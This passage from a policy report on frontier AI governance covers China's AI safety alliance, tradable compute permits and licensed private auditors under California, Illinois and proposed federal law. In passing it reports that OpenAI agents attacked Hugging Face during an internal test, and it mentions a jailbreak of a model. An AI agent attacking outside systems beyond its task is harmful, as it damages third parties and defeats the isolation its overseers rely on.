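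Some developers have also changed their practices. By October 2026, Z.ai had released GLM-5.3 in stages and ByteDance had created a new safety department. Both steps fit the Alliance's commitments, but they could equally be a response to competitors' accidents or to informal pressure from a regulator.

### Whether the Alliance is an association

Philippe Schmitter, Streeck's co-author, distinguished two kinds of corporatism. Under societal corporatism, organizations arise independently and bargain with the government. Under state corporatism, they depend for their position on the government, which may choose their leaders or decide who must join.

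The Alliance is much closer to state corporatism. Four central agencies guided its creation in 2017, and CAICT, which belongs to the industry ministry, leads it. CAICT therefore collects promises from the companies, invites them to be tested and runs the tests. Membership may bring useful contacts, but there is no sign that the Alliance has expelled anyone for unsafe work. It also lacks the legal power over its members that a self-regulatory organization would have.

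The Party also has more direct influence over the companies. According to Wu, by 2023 more than 92 per cent of large Chinese companies had a Party cell, a group of employees who are Party members and can supervise the board's decisions. These cells, and a regulator that can block the companies' products, give the Alliance the threat of state action that Streeck and Schmitter considered indispensable, but the Alliance lacks the independence to refuse a bad deal on its members' behalf.

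When China's industry ministry set up a standards committee for AI in December 2024, its 41 members included industry leaders, according to MLex's *China's MIIT forms AI-standardization committee with industry leaders* (2024). Their membership gives the government technical knowledge that its own staff may not have, but companies can also use the committee to argue for standards they already meet.

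### Wu's convergence argument

Wu thinks that such arrangements have made Chinese companies co-regulators and that something similar has happened in the United States. American states and companies have written many of the rules there because the federal government long preferred free markets and has limited constitutional powers. In China the central government sets the goals, but local governments depend on companies for technology and compete to attract them. Companies in both countries can play jurisdictions off against each other. Wu concludes that the two systems are converging on fragmented oversight from opposite starting points, and calls the result "techno-federalism".

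Much of the Chinese evidence comes from courts and online shopping. A court in Shenzhen uses a private company's language model to draft recommendations for judges. In a study that Wu cites, Chinese courts upheld platforms' rules and decisions in over 98 per cent of e-commerce cases. The companies in these examples have real influence over local institutions, but a dispute between a shopper and a merchant is very different from a decision to release a frontier model.

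The 2026 rules are a harder test of the argument, but some of them support it. Beijing's final rules on human-like AI companions dropped several requirements that companies would have found hard to meet, according to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026). But they also tightened protections for children, so the companies did not get everything they wanted.

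The export rules are harder to reconcile with the idea that companies can play one city off against another. Central ministries drafted them, and DeepSeek and MiniMax registered within a week. The draft would also require a licence to transfer control of a covered technology to a foreigner, even if the company had moved abroad. In December 2025 Meta agreed to buy Manus, a Chinese start-up that had relocated to Singapore, and Chinese authorities reversed the deal after a security review. A company could not have escaped that review by turning to another city.

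American policy moved in a similar direction when Lutnick took Fable 5 off the market in June. Neither government left that kind of decision to companies or local officials. Both relied on export control, which let them act without first passing a general AI law. On this point, the two countries are converging somewhat towards central government control. Wu's account works better for data centres and subsidies, where Chinese cities still have a lot of freedom.

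### What the government wants from its developers

Beijing can stop any company it chooses to. Wu remarks that the central authorities always had the power to control local governments and lacked only the capacity to use it well. Something similar is probably true of the government's power over AI developers. It can inspect any company it likes, but it first has to know which training run or internal test deserves attention, and it learns little about either from registration.

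The Chinese government has reasons to let developers move quickly. About 50 Chinese companies were developing AI models when Wu wrote, though Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, had argued that China needed only two or three good ones. The others survive partly because local governments want leading AI companies of their own. Publishing model weights has helped Chinese developers win users abroad even though American chip controls limit their computing power. A strict rule on open release would therefore take away one of their main advantages over American competitors.

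The country's leaders have not settled this conflict. In early July 2026, Reuters reported that the Commerce Ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss curbs on foreign access to their most advanced models. The options included barring public release, according to CNAS (2026). The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026) reports that nine days after the Reuters report, President Xi told a conference in Shanghai to seize a "rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source", but also warned about the pace of AI. The October draft leaned towards openness. It exempted technology that was already public and provided for simpler procedures, including automatic licences, for exports of open-source AI.

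## Tradable permits for training compute

As of early December 2026, no country has a market in permits to train AI models. The United States licenses chip exports buyer by buyer, and Chinese cities subsidize computing power, but neither country caps total domestic training. Under a permit system, a government would set a cap, divide it into permits and let developers trade them, so the market would determine who does the training.

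Three regulated exchanges, including CME Group, have announced competing compute products, according to Gupta in *AI compute has a governance problem*. A compute future would let a company fix today what it pays for computing power later but, unlike a tradable permit scheme, would not limit how much anyone trains.

### Three schemes on paper

The proposal closest to frontier oversight is Joel Christoph's *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, published on the World Economic Forum's website in February 2026. Christoph suggests that a regulator first define which training runs are high-stakes, using compute thresholds and other signs of capability, and then cap the total compute for those runs over a set period. Developers would need permits for each run, and independent evaluators would help set a risk multiplier that raises or lowers the number of permits required.

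Suppose a run uses 10 units of compute and permits cost 5 each. A developer with strong safeguards and a multiplier of 0.8 needs 8 permits and pays 40. One with weak safeguards and a multiplier of 1.5 needs 15 and pays 75. Good safeguards are therefore worth 35 to a developer, whereas a plain permit system, as the first section noted, does not make developers more careful in any single run. But the evaluators would have to rate a model before its developer trained it, or correct the bill afterwards. The multiplier also loosens the cap, because 30 permits would cover 37.5 units of compute if every developer earned 0.8.

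Christoph would have inspectors audit runs at random rather than watch every run in real time, and penalties would rise with repeated offences. A developer saves 5 for every permit it fails to buy, so if inspectors catch one such run in four, the penalty has to exceed 20 per missing permit to deter this. Rising penalties work best against companies that commit frequent, small offences. But a frontier developer may start only one or two very large runs a year, so even the first penalty would have to be severe.

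Bornstein and Bedi (2026), in *AI Cap-and-Trade*, have different aims. They want to reduce AI's electricity use and help smaller companies compete. They would cap inference, the computation that a finished model performs when customers use it, and leave training uncapped because they fear that a general cap would damage research. Each company would receive free allowances according to the formula

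*A* = *O* × *B* × *C*,

where *A* is the number of allowances, *O* is the company's computation, *B* is a benchmark for the power needed per unit of computation, and *C* is an adjustment that officials can use to reward or penalize a company. With *O* at 100, *B* at 0.9 and *C* at 1, a company receives 90 allowances. If its data centres need only 0.75 units of power per unit of computation, it uses 75 and can sell 15. If they need 1, it must buy 10 or do less.

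Bornstein and Bedi prove that companies compute less under their scheme, but the proof assumes that each company's allowance is fixed. In their model, a company that pays *a* for each operation performs (*k*/*a*)^(1/(*k*+1)) operations, where *k* describes how quickly extra computation improves its results. A permit price *b* raises the cost of each operation to *a* + *b*. If *k* is 1 and *a* and *b* are both 0.01, the number of operations falls from 10 to about 7. But under their formula, a company later receives more allowances if it computes more, which gives back part of what it paid. The formula pushes companies to use less power per operation but sets no firm limit on the number of operations. The scheme also covers only inference for consumers, so it would not have applied to the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face during an internal test.

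The third scheme comes from the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario the group offers as a recommendation, not a forecast. In it, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence until 2040, partly by capping the production of robots and computing hardware at fourfold growth a year. A review, *Plan A by AI 2040*, reports that the American cap in 2032 would be 5 billion H100-equivalent chips. At the efficiency assumed in the first section, that many chips would reach 10^26 FLOP in 50 seconds, so the cap would slow the industry's growth without preventing any particular training run. The reviewer expects dividing the caps between the two countries to be the hardest part of the deal to negotiate. A per-person limit would reduce China's lead, while Washington would object to caps based on what each country has when it signs.

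A cap on specialized chips could also push developers towards consumer chips. According to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, the plan allows for a similar cap on consumer chips, or a redesign that makes them useless for AI training, if production approaches about twice its current level.

### Three developers and thirty permits

Suppose developers A, B and C would use 20, 15 and 10 units of compute if permits cost nothing. Each wants one unit less for every step the price rises, so at a price *p* they want 20 − *p*, 15 − *p* and 10 − *p*. The government caps the total at 30 and gives each developer 10 permits. Demand equals the cap when

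45 − 3*p* = 30,

which gives a price of 5. A then uses 15 units, B uses 10 and C uses 5. A buys 5 permits from C for 25, and B neither buys nor sells.

The first extra unit is worth almost 10 to A and the last is worth 5, so the five together are worth 37.5. They were worth 12.5 to C, so the trade creates a gain of 25, which A and C happen to split equally. Trade reduces the value of the training that the three developers lose under the cap from 62.5 to 37.5, while total training stays the same.

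A developer can also escape the cap by moving abroad. Bornstein and Bedi call this "AI leakage" and favour free permits because of it. In the example, A loses 12.5 by training less than it would like and pays 25 for extra permits, so leaving would save it 37.5. If the government auctioned all the permits, A would pay 75 and leaving would save it 87.5. Free permits therefore cut the saving from leaving by more than half, but they also give developers assets worth 150 that the public could have sold. Christoph would spend auction revenue on auditors and testing centres in countries that lack them. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) includes state-issued compute permits in a survey of ways to share the income from AI more widely.

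A rich developer might buy all the permits to keep its competitors from training. B's permits are worth 100 to B, and C's are worth 50 to C, so A would have to pay at least 150 for them. A can use only 10 of these 20 permits, and those 10 are worth 50 to it, so the purchase costs A at least 100 more than the permits are worth for its own training. A might still buy them if selling models without competition brought in more than 100. Ten permits would then go unused, and one company would do all the training. The government could prevent this by limiting each holder to 15 permits, which would still allow the useful trade between A and C.

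Even that trade has a drawback for safety, because A's training grows from 10 units to 15. If danger depends on how capable the most advanced model is, and not on the total amount of training, trading increases the danger even when total training stays within the cap. Letting developers save permits for later years, as Bornstein and Bedi would, adds to this problem, since A could save up for one enormous run. An overseer worried about the most capable model would do better to limit the size of each run and let developers trade permits only within that limit.

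### Weitzman's rule

The government could also tax compute. A tax of 5 per unit would lead the same developers to use 15, 10 and 5 units, just as the permits do. Hsu notes in *Prices versus quantities* that both instruments move the cuts to whoever can make them most cheaply. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that a government could introduce a tax quickly because tax authorities already have the means to enforce one.

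The difference matters when officials misjudge what compute is worth to developers. Suppose that every unit turns out to be worth 2 more than they expected. Under the tax, total use rises from 30 to 36. Under the cap, it stays at 30 and the permit price rises from 5 to 7. In 1974 the economist Martin Weitzman worked out which of these outcomes does more damage. The rule in Weitzman's *Prices vs. Quantities* is

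Δ = σ²*B*″ ÷ (2*C*″²) + σ² ÷ (2*C*″).

Applied to compute, the symbols mean the following:

- Δ is the expected net benefit of the best price minus that of the best quantity, so a positive Δ favours a tax.
- σ² is the variance of the officials' error about marginal cost, which here is what developers lose by giving up one more unit of training.
- *C*″ is how fast that marginal cost rises with each further unit given up.
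- *B*″ is how fast the public benefit of giving up one more unit changes. It is normally negative, because the first units given up prevent the most harm.

Δ has the same sign as *C*″ + *B*″, so uncertainty about costs does not change which instrument is better, but it does make the choice more important. In the example, the price has to rise by a third of a step to reduce total use by one unit, so *C*″ is 1/3. If officials misjudge marginal cost by 2 in either direction, σ² is 4. Δ is then 4.2 if *B*″ is −0.1, which makes a tax better, and −12 if *B*″ is −1, which makes a cap better.

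For carbon dioxide, economists who apply the rule mostly prefer a tax. Weitzman (2018), in *Prices or Quantities Dominate Banking and Borrowing*, explains that the damage comes from all the gas in the atmosphere, to which a few years of emissions add little. Each extra tonne therefore does about the same harm whatever the total for those years, so *B*″ is close to zero. By contrast, a single training run could produce a dangerous model. If harm rises steeply past some point, *B*″ is large and negative near that point, and under the rule a cap is better.

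The argument for a cap depends on how much officials know about where the threshold for harm is. Suppose that training does no harm until the total reaches a threshold, and then does harm worth 100. If officials know that the threshold is a little above 30, they should choose the cap, because a small misjudgement under the tax takes developers to 36. If the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 20 and 60, each extra unit in that range raises the chance of reaching it by 2.5 percentage points, and so raises expected harm by 2.5. Because this increase is constant, *B*″ is zero and the rule favours a tax. Nobody knows where such a threshold lies for AI, which weakens the usual argument that a possible catastrophe calls for a cap.

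There are still reasons to prefer a cap. Weitzman's formula compares average results and treats both curves as smooth, while a government may care more about avoiding the worst outcome. *Prices vs. Quantities* (Kang, 2026) studies a regulator that has this priority and knows the average harm per unit but not which buyers cause it. For a harmful good, this regulator's best policy is a ceiling. A tax could do better if the regulator knew that the buyers who most want compute do the least harm per unit, because the tax would then mainly discourage the more harmful buyers. For frontier AI, the opposite seems more likely. But Kang's ceiling applies to each buyer separately, so it supports a limit on each developer more than a market in which developers trade permits.

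### Better algorithms and a fixed cap

A cap and a tax are both based on the number of operations, and developers keep learning to do more with each operation. If algorithms become three times as efficient in a year, 30 units do the work that 90 did a year earlier. A tax of 5 per unit weakens at the same rate. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing the text that models produce, gives the example of a company that halves its tax bill by halving the computation it uses to produce the same output. Legal compute thresholds weaken in the same way.

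| Efficiency gain per year | What 30 units can do after one year | After three years | Cap that would keep capability constant after three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 60 | 240 | 3.75 |
| 3 times | 90 | 810 | 1.1 |
| 6 times | 180 | 6,480 | 0.14 |

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the whole range in the table, roughly twofold to sixfold a year, based on a 2024 study. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) cites a later estimate of about sixfold. It also puts the growth in effective compute, which combines better algorithms, better hardware and higher spending, at about tenfold a year. A cap counted in FLOP would limit the growth from hardware and spending, but not the growth from algorithms.

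*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) suggests that algorithmic progress may have no single rate. The paper starts from an earlier estimate that algorithms became 22,000 times as efficient in ten years, or 2.7 times a year. For small models, however, the gain may have been only 20 times over the decade, or about 1.35 times a year, which is slower than the improvement in hardware. The move to the transformer design that current language models use accounted for 72 per cent, on a logarithmic scale, of the gains the paper measured at 2023 levels of compute. Most of the rest came from a better balance between the size of a model and the amount of data it learns from. If future progress comes in similar jumps, a cap that the government cuts by a fixed fraction every year will be too strict in some years and far too lax after a jump.

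Officials would also find it hard to measure the rate in time to act on it. One method is to look for new models that match an older model's performance with less compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) uses this method to check its main estimate and warns that careless use can produce absurd results. If a model needs a fifth of the compute of one released a month earlier, simple extrapolation gives a yearly improvement of 5^12, or about 244 million times. Developers would also know about a better algorithm before the government did, and would have good reason to keep quiet if announcing it meant a lower cap.

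A cap can become looser in this sense even as permits become much more expensive. According to the *International AI Safety Report*, the training compute of the largest models has grown about fivefold a year. Suppose that A, B and C want five times as much compute next year (100, 75 and 50 units at a zero price) and respond to price as before. If the cap stays at 30, the permit price rises from 5 to 72.5. A then uses 27.5 units, B uses 2.5, and C stops training and sells all its permits. The government would face heavy pressure to raise the cap, even though better algorithms would give it reason to lower it.

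Developers can also shift computation from training to use, which a cap on training does not limit. A reasoning model works through a problem at length before answering, and this extra computation can partly make up for less training. Bornstein and Bedi estimate that a company with 2.5 billion prompts a day uses around 10^27 operations a year to answer them, roughly the scale the largest training runs were approaching. A cap on both training and use would cover this computation, but it would also ration ordinary customers' questions. The boundary between training and use is also hard to police, because developers now train models partly by having them attempt tasks and grading the results, which looks much like ordinary use from outside.

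### Sulphur, carbon and compute

Supporters of permits point to two large pollution markets. The American sulphur market mainly covers coal-burning power plants, whose sulphur dioxide causes acid rain. The European carbon market covers power plants, factories and some transport.

| | American sulphur market | EU carbon market | Compute permits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1995 | 2005 | Proposed only |
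| Measurement | Monitors in the chimneys | Mostly calculated from the fuel burned and checked by outside verifiers | Records kept by developers and cloud companies |
| Traders | Owners of more than 2,000 generating units | Operators of roughly 10,000 sites | Perhaps a dozen developers, in competing countries |
| Result | Power plants' emissions over 40 per cent lower in 2007 than in 1990 | Emissions about 47 per cent lower | None yet |

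Trading did not cause all of the fall in emissions. Cheaper low-sulphur coal also helped in America, and the growth of wind and solar power helped in Europe. Christoph recalls that European governments at first handed out too many permits and the price crashed, and that the market recovered after regulators tightened the cap. A Californian market for two air pollutants also began with too many permits in the 1990s, and it cut emissions much more slowly than planned. In the three-developer example, any cap above 45 would make permits worthless. Europe could tolerate some lax years because carbon dioxide does its damage slowly. In a lax year for AI, a developer could train a dangerous model and publish its weights, and lowering the cap the next year would not undo the release.

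Christoph thinks compute is at least as easy to measure as carbon, but regulators cannot yet independently verify a developer's total, as the first section explained. A developer could also save a great deal on permits by reporting training as customer use, whereas a power company gains nothing by relabelling its sulphur. Weitzman's 1974 paper mentions a similar difficulty with open-pit mines, where it is hard to measure the pollution seeping into the ground but fairly easy to check that the owner has installed the right equipment. Inspectors may likewise find it easier to check that an AI developer isolates its agents than to count every computing operation.

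The small number of traders is harder to fix. In the example, C is the only seller. Its five permits are worth 12.5 in total to C and 37.5 to A, so any price between 2.5 and 7.5 per permit would leave both better off, and the price they agree on depends on how well each bargains. With thousands of traders, competition would narrow that range. C may also refuse to sell at any price if A would use the permits to train a better competing model. Two power stations in different states rarely have this problem. Bornstein and Bedi call the market for the most advanced AI an oligopoly, which weakens their hope that small companies will support themselves partly by selling allowances. Regular government auctions would help, since developers could then buy permits without relying on a competitor to sell them.

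A tonne of carbon dioxide has the same effect on the climate wherever it is emitted, but two equal amounts of compute can produce very different models. A developer that uses 10 units to train a translation model pays the same as one that uses 10 units to train a model able to design viruses, unless evaluators can tell the models apart well enough to set Christoph's multiplier. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* defends using compute only to pick out models for closer examination, in which case a mistake about a harmless model wastes some of an inspector's time. Under a permit system, the harmless model's developer would pay for every run, and the dangerous model could go ahead once its developer had paid.

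## Private auditors under public licence

Christoph's permit scheme relies on independent evaluators to tell careful developers from careless ones. Other American proposals would create a market of evaluators, in which the government would license private bodies to examine developers and each developer would hire one. Illinois and California passed laws in 2026 that partly adopt this model, and a bill in Congress would go further.

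### Competing regulators

The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, described a system of licensed private regulators in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020). In their proposal, the government sets the outcomes it wants, such as a maximum rate of accidents, and licenses companies or non-profits to achieve them. Each regulator chooses its own methods, such as monitoring hardware or risk assessments. Developers must buy the services of a licensed regulator but can choose which one, and the government checks whether the regulators achieve the required outcomes.

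The regulators compete on matters such as cost and convenience, but they are not supposed to compete on how well they achieve public goals, because the government sets that level for all of them. A private regulator can pay engineers more than a ministry can, and change its methods without waiting for a new law. *Regulatory Markets* (2023), a later version of the argument, adds that private regulators could adapt their services to countries with different requirements, which might help countries without frontier developers, such as Australia. The paper concedes that regulatory markets will not work in all circumstances.

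Frontier AI may be one of the harder cases, because the worst outcomes are rare. Suppose a developer under a lax regulator has a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and one under a strict regulator has half that. After ten years, the first has about a 90 per cent chance of a clean record and the second about 95 per cent. The government could learn very little from their records about which regulator deserved its licence. Officials would have to judge the regulators' methods instead, which takes much of the expertise that the government had hoped the regulators would supply.

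### Oversight in return for protection from lawsuits

Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, makes the system voluntary and gives developers a reason to join. It would work as follows:

1. A legislature authorizes a government body to license private certifiers, as many as it sees fit.
2. A developer that wants to take part chooses one of them.
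3. The certifier checks whether the developer meets a heightened standard of care.
4. If it does, the developer gains protection from tort claims, which are private lawsuits for harm, when customers misuse its models.
5. The government supervises the certifiers and takes away the licence of any that is lax.

The protection depends on a certificate from a licensed body, so a developer also has something to lose if its certifier is careless. Ball would keep other kinds of liability, such as liability under consumer protection law.

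Ball wants certifiers to examine whole companies, including the models they use internally, because he thinks thresholds for individual models go out of date too quickly. If OpenAI had joined such a scheme, a certifier could have examined the internal test behind the Hugging Face attack. He also expects certifiers to pass safety research between developers, who might break competition law if they shared it directly.

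The incentive to join depends on the threat of liability, which is itself a limited deterrent. If oversight costs 4 a year, a developer that expects misuse claims to cost 10 will join, but one that expects claims of 2 will stay out. Certification also removes a reason to be careful, because a certified developer no longer pays for harm its customers cause. Its level of care then depends on what the certifier demands. A person harmed by such misuse could sue only the customer, who may have no money.

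### What was left of California's SB 813

In February 2025 the California senator Jerry McNerney introduced SB 813 as a bill about how long occupational therapists must keep their records. A month later he replaced the text with a scheme close to Ball's. The two schemes are connected through Fathom, an organization where Ball was a fellow and which the California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026) names as the source of the bill.

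The successive drafts, which the news organization CalMatters reproduces in *SB 813* (2026), became steadily weaker. Under the March 2025 draft, the Attorney General would designate private bodies to certify AI models. Certification would be a defence against any claim for injury or property damage caused by the model, a broader protection than Ball proposed. The May draft reduced this to a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which an injured person could rebut with evidence. In January 2026 McNerney removed the presumption and gave the job of designating the private bodies to a new state commission. From June the commission was also to write minimum and advanced safety standards.

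An amendment on 24 August removed both the commission and its standards, according to the amendment dates in LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026). It also barred the private bodies, now called independent verification organizations, from any financial dependence on the companies they assess. Two days later, another amendment removed this ban and let them accept market-rate payment from those companies, as long as the amount does not depend on the result.

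Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on 9 September. California's Government Operations Agency must now write criteria for designating verification organizations and procedures for suspending them. Designated organizations will report on their methods and funding every year. No developer has to hire one, and *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, calls the law a voluntary framework. In a lawsuit, an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the outcome. The law gives developers little reason to take part, because it neither requires them to nor offers the liability protection that was supposed to replace a requirement.

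### What each law requires

California enacted a second law, AB 1405, on the same day. Illinois had passed SB 315 in the summer, and the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) is before Congress.

| | SB 813 (California) | AB 1405 (California) | SB 315 (Illinois) | FRONTIER Act (federal) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status in early December 2026 | Enacted 9 September | Enacted 9 September | Signed 6 July | Bill under revision |
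| Duty on developers | None | None; audits of compliance with state law must come from registered auditors | Annual compliance audit | Annual compliance audit; the largest also need continuous assessment |
| Who qualifies as an auditor | Bodies the state designates for their expertise and independence | Anyone who registers and meets the independence rules | An independent third party | Auditors with expertise in frontier safety; licensed verifiers for the largest developers |
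| Who pays | The developer | The developer | The developer, which hires the auditor | The developer |
| What the auditor sees | Whatever the developer agrees to show | The same, but the report must list gaps in access | The law sets access requirements | Licensed verifiers can see unredacted records at any time |
| Start | Criteria due by 1 January 2028 | 1 January 2029 | Audits from 1 January 2028 | Audits a year after enactment |

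AB 1405 regulates the auditors. Under the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), they must give the state a description of their services and procedures, but they do not have to pass an examination. An auditor may not assess its own work, or assign anyone who in the previous 12 months held a responsible job at the same company in the area under audit. Individual auditors may not negotiate for a job with the developer while auditing it. An earlier draft would have barred them from taking such a job for a year afterwards. Licensed accountants can follow their own profession's rules instead.

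The auditor gives its report to the developer, and the law does not require either of them to publish it or send it to the state. Officials can investigate an auditor after somebody reports misconduct, then remove it from the register or refer the case to the Attorney General. But California does not currently require frontier developers to have an outside audit.

DLA Piper (2026) finds Illinois's law very similar to California's and New York's frontier laws, except that it requires audits. All three require large developers to publish and follow a frontier AI framework, a document that explains how they manage catastrophic risks. In Illinois, a developer that earned more than $500 million in the previous year must also hire an independent third party every year to audit its compliance. According to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), the law also sets rules on the auditor's access and on publishing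 the results, and requires the frameworks to address risks from internal use.

A compliance audit mainly checks whether a developer does what it promised. If the developer promises tests before each release but includes only a vague sentence about isolating agents in its framework, the auditor can confirm that the tests took place but will find little to criticize about the isolation. An audit before the July attack on Hugging Face would have been useful only if OpenAI's framework had contained specific rules on isolation. The audits also take place only once a year, and that attack lasted three days.

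The penalties are light. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) puts the maximum at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A developer with annual revenue of $500 million takes in $1 million in less than a day, so bad publicity after a critical audit would probably worry it more.

### The FRONTIER Act

The Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act in the House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. It covers companies that have trained, or started training, a model with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. All of them would have to publish a report on each new frontier model and report serious safety incidents. Other duties depend on a company's size over the previous three years, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's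 office. A company with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in spending on AI development would also need a published framework and an annual compliance audit. A company with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in such spending would also have to retain a federally licensed verification organization.

Besides checking compliance, the verifier has to assess whether the developer's safeguards achieve "acceptable" risk mitigation, which the bill defines as enough to make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This comparison leaves so much to judgement that two honest verifiers could disagree about how many jobs or medical discoveries would justify a small chance of a disaster.

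A verifier applying for a licence must show that it is independent of the AI industry and submit a plan of its methods. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) requires the government to revoke the licence if models that the verifier passed turn out to have unacceptable safeguards. The verifier can keep its licence if it pointed out the problem and recommended an adequate remedy but the developer failed to act. This exception gives verifiers a strong reason to put their doubts in writing.

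If the verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary could then restrict the model's development, internal use or release. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a new finding and renewed it. The developer could demand a hearing at which the Secretary would have to justify the order. No other federal power could restrict a model on these grounds.

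Lutnick's order against Fable 5 lasted 18 days, so the bill's time limits would not have shortened it. But the bill defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The government would have struggled to show such a risk if Anthropic's account of the jailbreak is accurate. The power to restrict internal use could also have covered OpenAI's tests in July, though probably too late to prevent the attack.

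Officials could raise the compute threshold above 10^26 but could not lower it as algorithms improved. A company that had never trained a model above the threshold could therefore release a dangerous model without being covered by the Act. The European Commission, by contrast, can designate a model as posing systemic risk even if it falls below the EU's threshold.

### Whether stricter state laws would survive

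The original version of the bill would have ended Illinois's audits by preempting, or displacing, state law. Section 9 barred states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits or incident reports, and the summary listed the Illinois, California and New York laws as targets.

Technology companies have sought federal preemption of state AI laws because complying with one law is cheaper than complying with fifty. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on such laws from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The White House also opposed individual state bills, including a Utah Republican's frontier AI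 bill, which it called "unfixable" and which died in the state senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

In June 2026 Obernolte and Trahan published a much larger draft that would have suspended state laws on AI development for three years. A group of 203 state lawmakers objected that companies would use the suspension in court against other state measures. The FRONTIER Act's ban was narrower and left states free to regulate those who use AI and to protect children.

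On 19 November, after the Democrats had won the House, Trahan published a new summary that changes the ban to "floor preemption". The federal law would override weaker state laws but leave in place those that protect the public more. By 29 November nobody had released the full text. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and perhaps a floor vote on a combined bill in December. The sponsors will have to reintroduce the bill if it does not pass before the new Congress meets in January.

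Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) raises the question of who would decide whether a state law is more protective. The Illinois audit requirement shows how difficult that decision could be. Suppose two companies have each trained a frontier model. The first earned $600 million last year and spent $900 million on AI development over three years, so it needs an audit in Illinois but not under the federal bill. The second earned $100 million and spent $2 billion over three years, so it needs a federal audit but not an Illinois one. Each law is stricter for one of the companies. A court that compared the laws as a whole might strike down Illinois's audits, while a court that compared them company by company would keep them for the first company.

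### Shopping for a lenient auditor

In all these schemes the developer chooses and pays its auditor, so an auditor known to be strict may lose business to a more lenient one. The same problem could affect the external auditors that six companies promised in the White House Accord of September 2026.

Suppose a developer pays its auditor 2 units a year and would retain the auditor for another five years after a favourable report. A critical report could then cost the auditor 10 units. If the government rechecks one report in five, and an auditor caught filing a false report loses a licence worth 60 units, the expected loss from a false report is 12 units. That is more than the 10 at stake, so the auditor does better by reporting honestly. If the government rechecks one in ten, the expected loss is 6 units, and the auditor does better by pleasing its client. Bans on fees that depend on the result,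 such as the one in SB 813, do not change this calculation, because the incentive comes from future contracts.

The problem is worse in frontier AI because so few companies will have spent $10 billion on AI development. A licensed verifier may have only three or four possible clients and can hardly afford to lose one. The government's threat to revoke a licence is also less believable if there are only two or three verifiers, because revoking one would leave some of the largest developers without an assessor, at least for a while, and give the remaining verifiers more power over prices.

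Ball says his proposal includes safeguards against a race to the bottom, mainly the loss of a licence. Hadfield and Clark rely on the government to hold every private regulator to the same outcomes. Both approaches depend on officials finding out when a private body has been lax.

### The audit trial in Gujarat

The best evidence on this problem comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, which requires highly polluting plants to have an annual environmental audit. Each plant traditionally chose and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different arrangement. They studied 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat over two years and randomly assigned 233 to the new system.

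For those plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a common pool. Other technical staff then repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on how accurate they were.

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particles in chimney smoke, when the true figure was 59 per cent. Auditors under the new system were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant was within the limit. The plants also reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical spread between plants. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which faced the greatest risk from honest reports because the regulator could close them down.

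The trial changed several things together, so it can't show exactly how much each contributed. Chimney smoke is also easier to check than a developer's safeguards. A second team can measure the same chimney a few days later and compare the numbers, but two teams that examine an AI model may use different tests and weigh the results differently. Still, the American laws have adopted very little of the Gujarat system:

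| Feature of the trial | California | Illinois | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | No | No | No |
| Payment from a common pool | No; SB 813 bars fees that depend on the result | No | No; an auditor and developer may not have a financial interest in each other |
| Random rechecks | No; officials can investigate complaints | None in the official summary | None in the summary; Congress's auditors would report on the verifiers' independence |
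| Reward for accuracy | No | No | No, but a verifier that misses a failure can lose its licence |

Random assignment conflicts with the idea of a regulatory market, in which regulators are supposed to improve because developers can choose among them. A government could keep some competition by choosing the auditors itself. Developers would pay a levy, officials would assign a licensed auditor to each developer, and auditors whose work stood up best to rechecks would get more assignments. The auditors would compete to satisfy the government rather than the developers. With only a few qualified auditors, some assignments would be predictable. A new auditor would also need time to learn how a developer works. Assignments of two or three years might be a reasonable compromise.

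### Paying regulators to look

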